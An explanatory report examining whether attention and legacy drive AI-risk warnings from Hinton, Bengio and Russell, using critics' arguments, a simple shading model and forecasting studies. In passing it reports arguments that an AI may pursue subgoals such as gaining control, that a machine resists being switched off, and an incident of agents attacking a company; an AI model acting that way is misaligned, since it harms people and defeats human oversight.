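# Prestige, attention and legacy as motives for senior scientists who warn about AI

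## Who warns, and what their critics say moves them

Since 2023, several scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence possible have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Most of the debate has been about whether they are right, and a smaller part has been about their motives. Some critics say the scientists benefit from giving these warnings, through interviews, invitations, a public role after retirement and perhaps kinder treatment by historians.

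Prestige, attention and legacy are non-monetary incentives. Prestige is the standing a scientist has with other scientists and the public, and it comes from years of work and from prizes. An attention reward is the extra interviews, readers, invitations or influence that a particular statement brings the person who makes it. A Nobel laureate keeps his prestige whatever he thinks about AI, but the attention reward depends on what he says. The motive claim is that a scientist warns, or warns more strongly, because of these rewards. The opposite is sincere concern, a worry the speaker holds and would state just as strongly without any reward. Whether salaries, shares or grants bias anyone's judgement is a separate question.

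### Three who warn and one who does not

Geoffrey Hinton, who is 78, did foundational work on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. That work won him the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, a year after he left Google. Critics of AI warnings target him more than anyone else in this report.

Hinton argues that an AI system mainly tries to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that on the way it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A subgoal is an intermediate aim, such as gaining more control, that helps with the assigned one. This could happen without any malicious human involved. In October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI, and he has replied to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker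 Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports his warning of a large-scale incident this year or next, perhaps a temporary blackout of financial or power systems.

But Hinton told the Guardian in the same November interview that he does not see himself as a doomer. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes his more ambivalent wording: "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it." He wants a regulator like the American drug agency that would make companies show that a model does more good than harm before they release it. According to a Romanian account of the interview, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he thinks humanity will find out within about a decade whether it can manage the risks and enjoy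 the abundance. Two weeks earlier, he had told the Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" unless developers make advanced AI care about people, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports. The two interviews are consistent because his extinction warning was always conditional, though a reader who saw only one of the headlines would not guess that.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He is now scientific director of LawZero, an organisation that works on what he calls Scientist AI, a design meant to make powerful systems honest about what they know and how uncertain they are. He objects that developers using the current approach cannot tell what they will get. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, he compared training an AI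 to raising a tiger cub that is charming when small, without knowing whether the adult will be friendly or dangerous. He has given a personal reason for speaking out. In a 2023 newspaper essay, he wrote that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them. In October 2025 he signed an open letter against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until it can be done safely.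 His case counts against the idea that scientists start warning about AI only late in their careers, because the first edition of the textbook, in 1995, already had a passage asking what happens if AI research succeeds.

LeCun disagrees with all three. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. He has called fears for humanity's survival "preposterous", and an interview from his Meta years, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, gives the reasons. One is that intelligence and the wish to dominate come apart. The wish belongs, he argues, to social species that live in hierarchies, and orangutans, which are clever and solitary, do without it. The other is about engineering: nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and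 put a thousand people on it untested, and designers will likewise make AI safe by degrees, with built-in objectives that its outputs have to respect. (TIME's editors added that trial and error in aviation had cost thousands of passengers their lives.)

LeCun does not think AI is harmless. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a podcast episode hosted by the investor Jacob Effron, he calls large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, intrinsically unsafe and a dead end on the road to human-level intelligence. He expects the industry to agree with him by early 2027. He also warns that predictions of mass unemployment are making high school students depressed, as Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*.

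### Four claims inside one

"He's only saying it for the attention" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it switch between these meanings without noticing.

A scientist might say in public that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent. (A figure like this, for extinction or a comparable disaster, is an extinction estimate; the numbers here are invented.) If he privately thinks the chance is close to nil, that is insincerity, because he does not believe his own warning. If he privately thinks it is 5 per cent, that is shading, which means stating a risk as higher or lower than one privately believes it to be. Most people would call both dishonest, but the scientist who shades does think there is something to worry about.

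In another version, he sincerely believes the 20 per cent figure, but he would have put it at 5 per cent on the same evidence if nobody had offered him a platform. This is motivated reasoning, in which people come to honestly believe what it is rewarding to believe, and he may not know it happened.

Alternatively, his reasoning may be sound and his warning candid. He may believe 20 per cent because of the evidence, while television producers never call the dozen equally qualified colleagues who would say 1 per cent. This selection effect gives the public a distorted picture even though nobody has misled anyone.

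Only the scientist in this last case has sincere concern as defined above. The motivated reasoner comes close because he does hold the worry, but he would not hold or state it as strongly without the reward. A scientist can enjoy the attention and still be sincere, as long as he would have said the same thing without it.

Each charge would also take different evidence to settle. Private letters that matched what a scientist said in public would rule out insincerity and shading, but not motivated reasoning. The selection effect is a complaint about editors, conference organisers and audiences rather than about the scientist.

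### What each critic alleges

Binoy Kampmark, a lecturer at RMIT University in Australia, made the bluntest accusation in May 2023, days after Hinton's departure from Google became news. He begins with a question to ask of anyone who criticises AI: "What do they stand to gain from adopting a particular stance?" He concludes that Hinton is looking for new opportunities and "preening himself with some heavy self-promotion". Kampmark objects that Hinton helped build the technology he now condemns, and that he left just over a month after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI projects. He adds that Hinton produced no criticisms or proposals for regulation while at Google, which "undercuts the sincerity of the move".

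Kampmark's charge of insincerity is narrow. He doubts that Hinton resigned for the reason he gave, but does not claim that Hinton privately thinks AI is safe or accuse him of exaggerating the danger. If anything, he finds the warning too soft, writing that Hinton's self-promotion takes the form of "mild condemnation".

The grounds are also weak. A sincere person, like a self-promoter, might choose to speak in a month when the public was already paying attention. Kampmark's own account of Google weakens the argument from Hinton's silence there. He describes the company as keen to muzzle internal debate and recounts how it parted with Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics there. If Google treated internal critics that way, a worried employee had reason to keep quiet until he left. This fits Hinton's statement that he left so that he could talk about the dangers "without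 considering how this impacts Google".

According to Știrile ProTV, Hinton says in a documentary screened in November 2026 that he feels a duty, and that his reputation makes him a spokesman and he must use it to the full for this cause. He admits that prestige gets him heard, and describes it as a tool rather than a prize. A vain man could say the same, but because Hinton is open about his platform, his critics can't cite concealment as evidence against him.

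Kyunghyun Cho objects to how the press covers Hinton and Bengio, and he shouldn't be listed among those who question Hinton's honesty. Cho is a machine-learning researcher at New York University who did early work on machine translation with neural networks, and Bengio once supervised him. In June 2023 he told VentureBeat that he had "immense respect" for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. He said people will differ about how likely various futures are and how bad each would be, and that these judgments are always partly subjective, which is fine. But he disliked the coverage of Hinton and Bengio, which he called "a typical example of a kind of heroism in science". He said many thousands of people have contributed to progress in machine learning, and stories about lone heroes hide this. He also thought the organisers of open letters deliberately put Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list of names.

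He explains the attention as a selection effect. Extinction is "a great story", sensational stories get more readers, and both "AI will kill us all" and "AI will cure everything" crowd out the small, real gains and harms. More harshly, he speaks of a "savior complex", but he attributes it to people in Silicon Valley and the effective altruism movement, whose donors paid for much of the work on extinction risk. He also says that scientists and policymakers wave artificial general intelligence, AI with the range of a human mind, like a magic wand to mesmerise the public. That comes nearer to a claim about motive, though he names no one. He rarely tells people what he thinks of AI risk, because he doubts that his authority matches his knowledge.

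LeCun has explained the warnings in more than one way. In the TIME interview he accounted for Hinton's alarm without mentioning any reward. He said Hinton rates the intelligence of language models more highly than LeCun does, and so suddenly concluded that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. Hinton's own account is similar. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton left Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Later in 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of "lying" about some AI risks to shut out competitors. LeCun did not go that far. He wrote, VentureBeat reported, that "some of these tech leaders" were genuinely worried, but that they were wrong, exaggerated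 the danger and had a superiority complex. He was writing about tech leaders and did not name Hinton or Bengio.

By 15 May 2026 LeCun had an explanation that did involve a reward. About forty minutes into Effron's podcast, he and Effron discussed why his views had diverged from Hinton's and Bengio's. In an edited translation by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, LeCun says that Hinton could declare victory, retire and give speeches on the dangers of AI. Editing and translation may have sharpened the remark, so it is better taken as the gist than as his exact words.

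Even in gist, LeCun's remark is ambiguous. It might only be a barbed account of events, since Hinton did retire and does give speeches. If it is a claim about motive, it comes closest to saying that Hinton reasoned from a wish. He was ready to believe that neural networks had nearly reached human-level intelligence because that belief let him treat his life's project as finished. This doesn't imply that he is lying. But a wish to declare victory would explain only why Hinton came to think AI was powerful, not why he came to think it was dangerous. He could just as well have toured the world celebrating the triumph of his ideas. To explain his alarm, LeCun also has to assume that audiences reward alarm more than triumph.

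None of the three critics makes much of a case against Bengio or Russell. Kampmark mentions neither, and Cho's only complaint involving Bengio is that other people have turned him into a hero.

Hinton has questioned other people's motives too, telling the Guardian he believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but do not care and would rather have the money. LeCun conceded to TIME that "there's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent". He has since left Meta and now chairs a company that is betting on language models being a dead end. He is also publicly known as the AI godfather who isn't afraid, so all four readings could apply to him as well.

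## How a reward for attention can change a warning

Attention can change what a scientist believes about AI risk or persuade him to speak publicly. It can also lead him to give a higher estimate of the risk or describe it in stronger words. Even if it doesn't change the scientist, it can influence whom editors and producers decide to call. These effects differ considerably in how much they could change what the public hears.

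### Belief and the decision to speak

If attention changes a scientist's beliefs about AI, it more likely does so by changing whom he meets and what he reads than by leading him to choose a belief for its rewards. After his first widely read interview, people who worry about AI write to him, invite him to their meetings and send him their papers, so he reads more arguments for danger than against it. When a sceptic attacks him in public, he looks for the flaw in the attack and, being clever, usually finds one. Once he has told a television audience that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, he would find it awkward to lower his estimate to 5 per cent. Although he thinks honestly about real arguments throughout, after two years he may still hold a much higher estimate than a colleague who started from the same evidence but received no such attention.

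Attention could also moderate a warning. Fame brings a scientist his best critics, who don't bother with unknown people. If his audience likes him for being calm, the invitations he gets, the things he reads and the enemies he makes will keep him calm. Hinton says his belief came before the interviews, in which case they can't have caused it, although the hope of them might have.

Experts also choose whether to speak publicly at all, and most never do. Suppose, as an invented example, that among a hundred honest experts, sixty put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, thirty put it at 10 per cent and ten put it at 50 per cent. Their average is 8.6 per cent. If one in twenty of those at 1 per cent speaks up, along with one in five of those at 10 per cent and half of those at 50 per cent, the average among the fourteen speakers is about 22 per cent.

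Attention can affect which scientists speak publicly even if none of them is vain. Someone who thinks humanity faces an even chance of disaster has more reason to spend a weekend writing a newspaper essay than someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred. The reward of attention widens this difference if editors give more space to alarming essays. But it could also narrow the gap between what scientists believe and what they say publicly. If worried scientists have kept quiet because they expect ridicule or trouble with an employer, the promise of a respectful hearing brings out views the public should already have heard.

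A scientist who waits to speak until somebody will listen isn't insincere for that reason. A warning that nobody hears does no good, so it is sensible to consider the size of the audience.

### A simple model of shading

Some algebra helps with the case that critics most often have in mind, in which the scientist says more than he believes. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that he privately believes and r the probability he states, both in percentage points. Each extra point he adds to r brings him attention that is worth b to him. Departing from his own belief costs him something, because he has a conscience and because colleagues may catch him. Assume that this cost grows with the square of the gap between r and p, at a rate set by a. He picks r to make the following as large as possible:

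b·r − (a/2)(r − p)²

One more point always brings him b in extra attention. One more point costs him a(r − p), which starts at nothing and rises as he moves away from his belief. He stops where the two are equal, at b = a(r − p), and therefore

r = p + b/a

Suppose he believes the risk is 5 per cent, b is 5 and a is 1, so b/a is five points. If he says 10 per cent, he gains 25 units of attention and suffers 12.5 units of discomfort. If he says 15 per cent, he gains 50 and suffers 50, which leaves him no better off than if he had told the truth. He therefore does best by saying 10 per cent.

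A colleague who believes 10 per cent and cares nothing for attention has b equal to zero, so she also says 10 per cent. Someone who believes 12 per cent but subtracts two points for fear of sounding hysterical would give the same figure. A listener knows the stated figure, r, but not the belief, p, or the adjustment, b/a, and so can't tell from the public statement alone how much of it is belief.

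Fear of sounding hysterical is a negative b, so the algebra also applies to people who play the danger down. A scientist whose friends, employer or followers reward calm might believe the risk is 5 per cent and say 2. LeCun conceded that working at Meta coloured his opinion, which is a similar pull, though he was describing an effect on his opinion and not a gap between his opinion and his statements.

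The squared cost implies a rather harsh view of people. Because the cost of a very small departure from the truth is close to zero, anyone who likes attention even slightly will shade their estimate a little. But many people are averse to saying anything they don't believe, however small the departure. To allow for that, the model can add an extra cost of c for every point of departure, starting with the first. The scientist then tells the exact truth as long as c is bigger than b. With b at 5 and c at 6, he says 5 per cent, and a modest rise in the number of interview requests doesn't change his answer. How many scientists have a large c depends on their character and can't be worked out from the algebra.

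Adding the same five points to every belief can't be right either. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand would say 5.1 per cent, a fiftyfold exaggeration, while someone who believes it is 40 per cent would say 45, which hardly anyone would call shading. A better model would make the penalty for exaggerating depend on the ratio of r to p, and then the people who were already worried would add the most points.

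Scientists can exaggerate more easily in words than in numbers. A colleague can't check a scientist's claim that catastrophe is "a real possibility", and in the model this means a smaller a. If vague wording cuts a to a quarter, b/a rises from five points to twenty, and a scientist who believes the risk is 5 per cent leaves his audience thinking it is about 25 per cent. He can do this without saying anything false. If he opens with extinction and mentions the conditions at the end, the headline writer will leave them out, as happened with Hinton's "toast" remark.

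It is unclear whether eminence increases or decreases shading. A famous scientist has less use for another interview than an unknown one, so his b should be lower. He also has no career left to lose, so his a should be lower too, and shading depends on the ratio of b to a. Suppose a young researcher has a b of 6 and an a of 2, and so shades by three points. If winning a Nobel Prize lowers her b to 2 and her a to 0.5, she shades by four points. If it lowers her b to 1 instead, she shades by two. "He's already famous, so why would he exaggerate?" and "he's retired, so what's to stop him?" are both fair arguments, but the first considers only b and the second only a.

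Eminence may not lower either quantity. A laureate's remarks travel round the world, so each point he adds to his estimate gives him more influence than it would give a lecturer, and he has a reputation built over forty years to lose. The motives behind b can also be unselfish. A scientist who believes the risk is 5 per cent, but thinks governments will ignore that figure and act on 10, could say 10 entirely out of concern for other people, though he would still be shading his estimate.

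### Whom the press calls

Suppose instead that all of the hundred honest experts are willing to talk. The press gives each of the sixty calm ones one appearance, each of the thirty in the middle two appearances, and each of the ten most worried ten appearances. The ten most worried experts then account for 100 of the 220 appearances. The average figure the audience hears is 25.7 per cent, three times the experts' real average of 8.6 per cent, even though nobody has exaggerated.

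If all hundred experts had dishonestly raised their estimates by five points and the press had treated them alike, the audience would have heard 13.6 per cent. In this example, the press's choice of guests distorts what the audience hears far more than universal exaggeration would. The press's selection also compounds with the experts' own decisions about whether to speak. If the press applies the same preferences to the fourteen experts who volunteered, five people provide 50 of the 65 appearances and the audience hears about 40 per cent.

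These weights are invented, and an outlet could favour the calm experts instead. If a business programme gives the calm experts ten appearances each, the middle ones two and the worried ones one, its viewers will hear an average estimate of 2.5 per cent. Editors are not wrong to give extra time to the ten worried experts. If a tenth of the qualified people in a field think there is an even chance of disaster, that is news, and a newspaper that gave them only a tenth of the space would arguably be underplaying it. The audience makes a mistake if it takes the average of what it hears for the average of what experts think. Cho's complaint that extinction makes "a great story" is about these weights.

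Selection also feeds back into the other routes. A scientist who notices which of his sentences get quoted can learn from it without planning to exaggerate.

### What economists found about forecasters

None of this shows that any real scientist shades a warning to get attention. The best evidence on how publicity affects published predictions comes from economic forecasting. Forecasters publish a number, often in December, and the statistics office publishes the actual figure about a year later. They also know the consensus, the average of everybody's forecasts, which is more accurate than almost any individual forecaster. Anyone who mainly wanted to be accurate would therefore stay close to the consensus, but many forecasters don't.

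*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes two motives that push forecasters in opposite directions. One is the wish to seem well informed, which pulls forecasts towards the consensus. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2 per cent, a forecaster's own research points to 4, and she trusts the two equally. Her honest forecast is 3, and clients who assume she is honest can work out that her research pointed to 4. But she expects growth of 3, so she expects her research to look a point too high when the figures come out. She would rather clients thought her research had pointed to 3, so she forecasts 2.5. If clients realise this, her forecasts become vague instead of biased, because they can still believe her about whether her research pointed above or below the consensus, but not about how far.

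A forecaster in a winner-take-all contest moves her forecast away from the crowd's. She is still most likely to be right if she says 3, but she would then share the credit with many others. A slightly more extreme forecast barely lowers her chance of being right and leaves fewer people to share the credit with. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines the two motives in one model. For a pure contest among very many forecasters, its formula gives about 3.2 with these figures.

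They then estimated which motive was stronger, using 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week printed between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters' private information was so unreliable that an honest forecaster should have given it a weight of about 0.13 and relied on what everybody knew for the rest. The actual forecasters gave it about 0.27, twice as much. On this estimate, they were competing to stand out, and the wish to look reliable had little influence. The calculation assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last, which the three economists admit isn't realistic, and that all the forecasters started from the same view of the economy. The economists also say that the pattern is consistent with simple overconfidence.

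*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who have no private information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Employers pay them for accuracy and for publicity, which is shared among those whose forecasts prove right. If employers pay only for accuracy, everyone forecasts the average outcome. If employers pay only for publicity, the forecasts spread out in proportion to the probabilities. For example, if a hundred forecasters all see a 50 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth, a 30 per cent chance of 3 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of 1 per cent, then fifty will forecast 2 per cent, thirty will forecast 3 per cent and twenty will forecast 1 per cent. None of them can gain by switching, because a less likely outcome has fewer forecasters to share the publicity. To a newspaper reader they would seem to disagree, even though they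 all accept the same probabilities.

The three economists, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this on 1,197 year-ahead growth forecasts by 129 firms in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, going back to 1976. They reasoned that an industrial company wants accurate forecasts for its own planning, while a one-man consultancy depends on being noticed. The independent forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus, by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.41 for banks and 0.37 for industrial corporations. The type of employer accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in distance from the consensus, a real effect that leaves most of the variation unexplained. The independents also had the largest errors. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and none of the four that beat it in the first decade did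 so again in the second.

People choose their employers, which weakens the argument that the need for publicity leads economists to odd opinions. An economist who already held such opinions may have found a bank uncomfortable and set up on his own.

Owen Lamont, a former employee of a forecasting firm, studied how forecasters changed over time. His paper *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, published in 2002 after circulating for some years, found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), he used Business Week's year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 computer models. For every ten years of experience, a forecaster moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus on economic growth, which is itself often only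 2 or 3 per cent. Age probably wasn't the cause, because forecasters who stayed with one employer hardly changed, while the forecasts of eleven people who founded consultancies under their own names became much more scattered. Lamont thought that a radical forecast makes its author look like "a dynamic, exciting type of guy" and that bad predictions hurt less than good ones help.

The finding that older and independent forecasters make more radical predictions is the one that sounds most like a charge against Hinton, an eminent man who left his employer late in life and took a more extreme position than most of his colleagues. The effect of independence seems more reliable than the effect of age, which hasn't held up especially well. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia,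 applied Lamont's test to the bank's own survey and got results that contradicted his. The paper attributes the contradiction to a difference in method between the two surveys. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's panel, and their results are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

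One obvious difference between the surveys is that Business Week prints names and the Philadelphia survey doesn't. If attention were the whole story, forecasters should calm down once nobody can see who they are. Marinovic and colleagues checked, and found the anonymous forecasts even more spread out than those in a survey that printed names. They offer a dull reason why anonymity might make little difference: according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same number they have already prepared for the public. (Anonymous surveys of AI researchers need a similar caution.)

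The forecasters may simply believe what they say. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann, who studied forecasts of American Treasury bill rates, argued in 1996 that forecasters who stray from the consensus are overconfident. Laster and colleagues offered their publicity model partly as a reply. The later paper *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individual forecasters change their predictions too much when news arrives, and that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters do too. Those people have no clients to impress, so some of the professionals' overreaction might also be honest error.

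A bold forecast may also be a good one, since the person making it may know something others don't. Marinovic and colleagues cite research by Michael Clement and Senyo Tse, who found that stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed close to other analysts' forecasts, and that analysts with better records were more likely to make bold forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a group that is in some ways closer to the AI scientists. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected more than 80,000 predictions over roughly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did worse than simple statistical rules. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock attributed much of this to how the experts thought. People who explain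 everything with one big idea make confident, quotable guests, but they forecast worse than people who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims. On that reading, the pattern is another selection effect, in which producers chose people whose judgement was already poor, rather than a result of fame.

For AI itself the nearest equivalent concerns dates. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of the technology, compared predictions of human-level AI that people had made publicly with answers that researchers gave to surveys. The public predictions tended to be earlier, by less than a decade at the median. People who expect AI soon may just be more likely to write about it, and the comparison says nothing about danger. (A different suspicion about dates is that forecasters put the great event just inside their own lifetimes, an idea known as the Maes–Garreau law.)

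### From growth rates to extinction

Somebody eventually checks a growth forecast against the outcome, but an extinction estimate can't be checked in the same way. A senior scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe within thirty years at 10 per cent will be dead or in his nineties when the period ends. Even then, nobody could judge his estimate, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. In the shading model, this removes much of *a*, leaving only his conscience and his colleagues' disapproval to restrain him.

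Economic theory suggests that when nobody checks predictions against outcomes, they could become either timid or exaggerated, depending on whether the audience takes boldness as a sign of knowledge. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who cared only about seeming well informed would all repeat the common view, since departing from it might reveal a mistake in their private information. They also describe a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which a manager knows how good his information is, the audience sees only what he does, and he exaggerates to look sure of himself. Audiences probably do take boldness as a sign of knowledge when the forecaster is a Nobel laureate.

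The pull towards the crowd depends on a shared expectation that clients can use to work out what the forecaster privately knew. Where public information is thin, that pull weakens, and forecasters have less to lose by being honest. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment that rewarded volunteers for seeming well informed to people who could check their reports against the facts. The volunteers told the truth more often when the facts were more uncertain to begin with. Since AI risk is highly uncertain, this is mildly good news for the honesty of people who discuss it, but their audience cannot yet check their warnings against the facts as the laboratory audience could.

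The contest for glory among forecasters is a poor model for warnings about AI. A forecaster strays from the consensus because she might turn out to be right and get her picture in Business Week. A scientist who correctly predicts human extinction won't survive to get the credit. The incentive could still apply to lesser disasters. People will be able to check Hinton's warning of a large-scale incident this year or next, and LeCun's prediction that the industry will come round to his view of language models by early 2027. Either man will get considerable credit if he is right. If Lamont was correct about how audiences treat bad predictions, being wrong won't do either of them much harm.

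The Rolodex hypothesis, which Laster and colleagues mention near the end of their paper but didn't test, is a better guide to the big warnings. It is named after the card index that journalists used to keep on their desks. Some forecasters may gain publicity from extreme views whether or not they ever prove correct, because journalists who need a permanent pessimist know whom to call. The publicity comes immediately, so a forecaster can benefit even from predicting an extinction that no one would survive. If the hypothesis is right, forecasters who rely on this publicity should stay on the same side of the consensus year after year. Hinton and Bengio have consistently been on the worried side since 2023, and LeCun on the other, but the same pattern would appear if they simply held stable opinions.

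In the contest models, forecasters get publicity by standing apart from the crowd, which they can do with a cheerful forecast as well as a gloomy one. Laster and colleagues found almost no tendency for any type of firm to forecast too high or too low. In five of their six categories the average deviation was under a tenth of a point, and the type of firm explained less than 1 per cent of the deviation. The independents made more extreme forecasts in both directions. So the forecasting studies support the claim that attention makes experts more extreme, but not the claim a critic of Hinton needs, that it makes them gloomier. The critic has to add that alarm about AI attracts more attention than excitement about it. That may be true, though people who promote AI also seem to get plenty of interviews.

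In the abstract of the published version, Laster and colleagues also separate intensive users of forecasts, who watch a forecaster's record closely, from occasional users, who flock to whoever did best last time. Most people who read about AI risk in a newspaper are occasional users, and Hinton did best last time. He backed neural networks through decades in which most of his field had given up on them. That is far better evidence of judgement than one lucky year of growth forecasts, but it is evidence of his judgement about which research would work. The four firms that beat the Blue Chip consensus in the first decade and lost to it in the second show that a good record may not last, even at the same task.

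Leaving a company might also change a scientist's warning. Independent forecasters' growth forecasts were about 0.45 points further from the consensus than those of forecasters in industrial corporations. A critic could compare this with Hinton's departure from Google and argue that, without an employer, he needed to attract attention. But the gap would look the same if corporate forecasters had been holding back and independents were saying what they thought. The independents' larger errors count against the idea that they were merely being frank. Nobody has error figures for extinction estimates, so they can't be tested this way.

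## Interviews, books and lecture invitations

Hinton gave several interviews in quick succession after leaving Google. By 8 May 2023 he had spoken to the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Wired, twice to Reuters, and at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. The rapper Snoop Dogg was also repeating Hinton's claim that AI is "not safe".

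Hinton did not support the open letter calling for a six-month pause, although more than 1,100 prominent people in technology had signed it and his support would have made another headline. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and on 5 May he tweeted that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

Three and a half years later, Geoffrey Hinton is still receiving invitations. In January 2025 he was on Boston public radio, and in April he returned to CBS to speak with a reporter who had first interviewed him nearly two years earlier (CBS, 2025). He went on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June. In October he was on a Canadian podcast whose producers wrote, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), that he may be even more famous for warning about AI than for inventing it. In November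 he discussed AI with the American senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, a conversation the Croatian site tportal covered in *Nove crne prognoze 'kuma AI-a'*.

Hinton was busier still in the autumn of 2026. He appeared on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September and briefed senators at the US Capitol a week later. He then gave a radio interview for WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). In October he spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, where he also gave the Telegraph the interview that IBTimes UK reported. That autumn he also gave the Gödel Lecture at Vienna's technical university, and his schedule included the TEDAI conference in the same city. On 12 November Channel 4 broadcast *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a two-hour documentary that had already played at the Tribeca festival, according to TechRadar's *How to watch AI* (2026).

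The news explains part of this. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and Newsnight wanted Hinton's opinion of a frightening prediction by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. An outsider can't tell from a full diary whether a scientist sought the appearances or just accepted invitations.

### How many people were listening

Only one of these appearances has a decent audience figure. The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a ninety-minute conversation with the podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, came out on 16 June 2025. By August it had 9.21 million YouTube views and about 208,000 likes (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025). A page of extracts, also titled *Godfather of AI*, listed 12.0 million views for the episode in May 2026, so about three quarters of the views came in the first couple of months. YouTube counts plays, and many viewers won't have watched all ninety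 minutes. The channel also had 12 million subscribers, which would help any guest attract an audience. We can't tell how much of the audience came to hear about extinction without comparing the figures for Bartlett's other guests.

There are no audience figures for the documentary, or for Russell's two main items, a book and a lecture series. The publisher of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* has released no sales figure. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series that Bertrand Russell (no relation) opened in 1948. The BBC chooses one lecturer in most years, so the invitation is a mark of prestige regardless of audience size. It also came a year before ChatGPT, when warning about AI was much less fashionable.

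Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, only LeCun has written a popular book about AI, *Quand la machine apprend*, which came out in France in 2019. Bengio's best-known book, *Deep Learning*, written with Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville, is a textbook. Hinton has never written a popular book. This counts a little against the idea that he is profiting from his fame, since publishers would presumably have paid well for his memoir. But a 78-year-old who loved attention might still choose interviews, which take an afternoon, over a book, which takes a year or two to write.

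### Who makes a warning louder

Authors have little control over how their warnings are packaged. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published a book about the ways technology might end civilisation, in which he put the odds of our getting through the century at no better than even. He called it *Our Final Century?*, but, as he told a TED audience in 2014, his British publisher removed the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Rees's argument was the same in both countries, but the American title made the danger sound more imminent.

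Bartlett's producers did something similar with Hinton. He usually estimates the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. He told reporters in Vienna that this means a serious possibility, but also that people will probably be fine if they do the right things, as Krone's *KI-Pionier* reports. The producers' blurb gives only the top of the range, as "a real 20% chance AI could lead to HUMAN EXTINCTION". The title of the audio version is about having already lost control, and the title of the video version is about people who keep silencing him. The blurb also uses the word "SILENCED", though he has 12 million views.

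News reports usually say Hinton left Google to warn the world about AI. He told the Financial Times in September 2025 that his leaving had less to do with fear of punishment than with retiring, and that the freedom to speak came with it. In his Vienna lecture he joked that leaving to speak freely was mainly a good storyline for the media. He said he had also just wanted to retire, although he really had become quite frightened of AI that year. Kampmark doubted in 2023 that Hinton had resigned for the reason he gave, and Hinton now partly agrees. This counts against legacy as his motive, since someone trying to improve his reputation would have kept the more heroic version.

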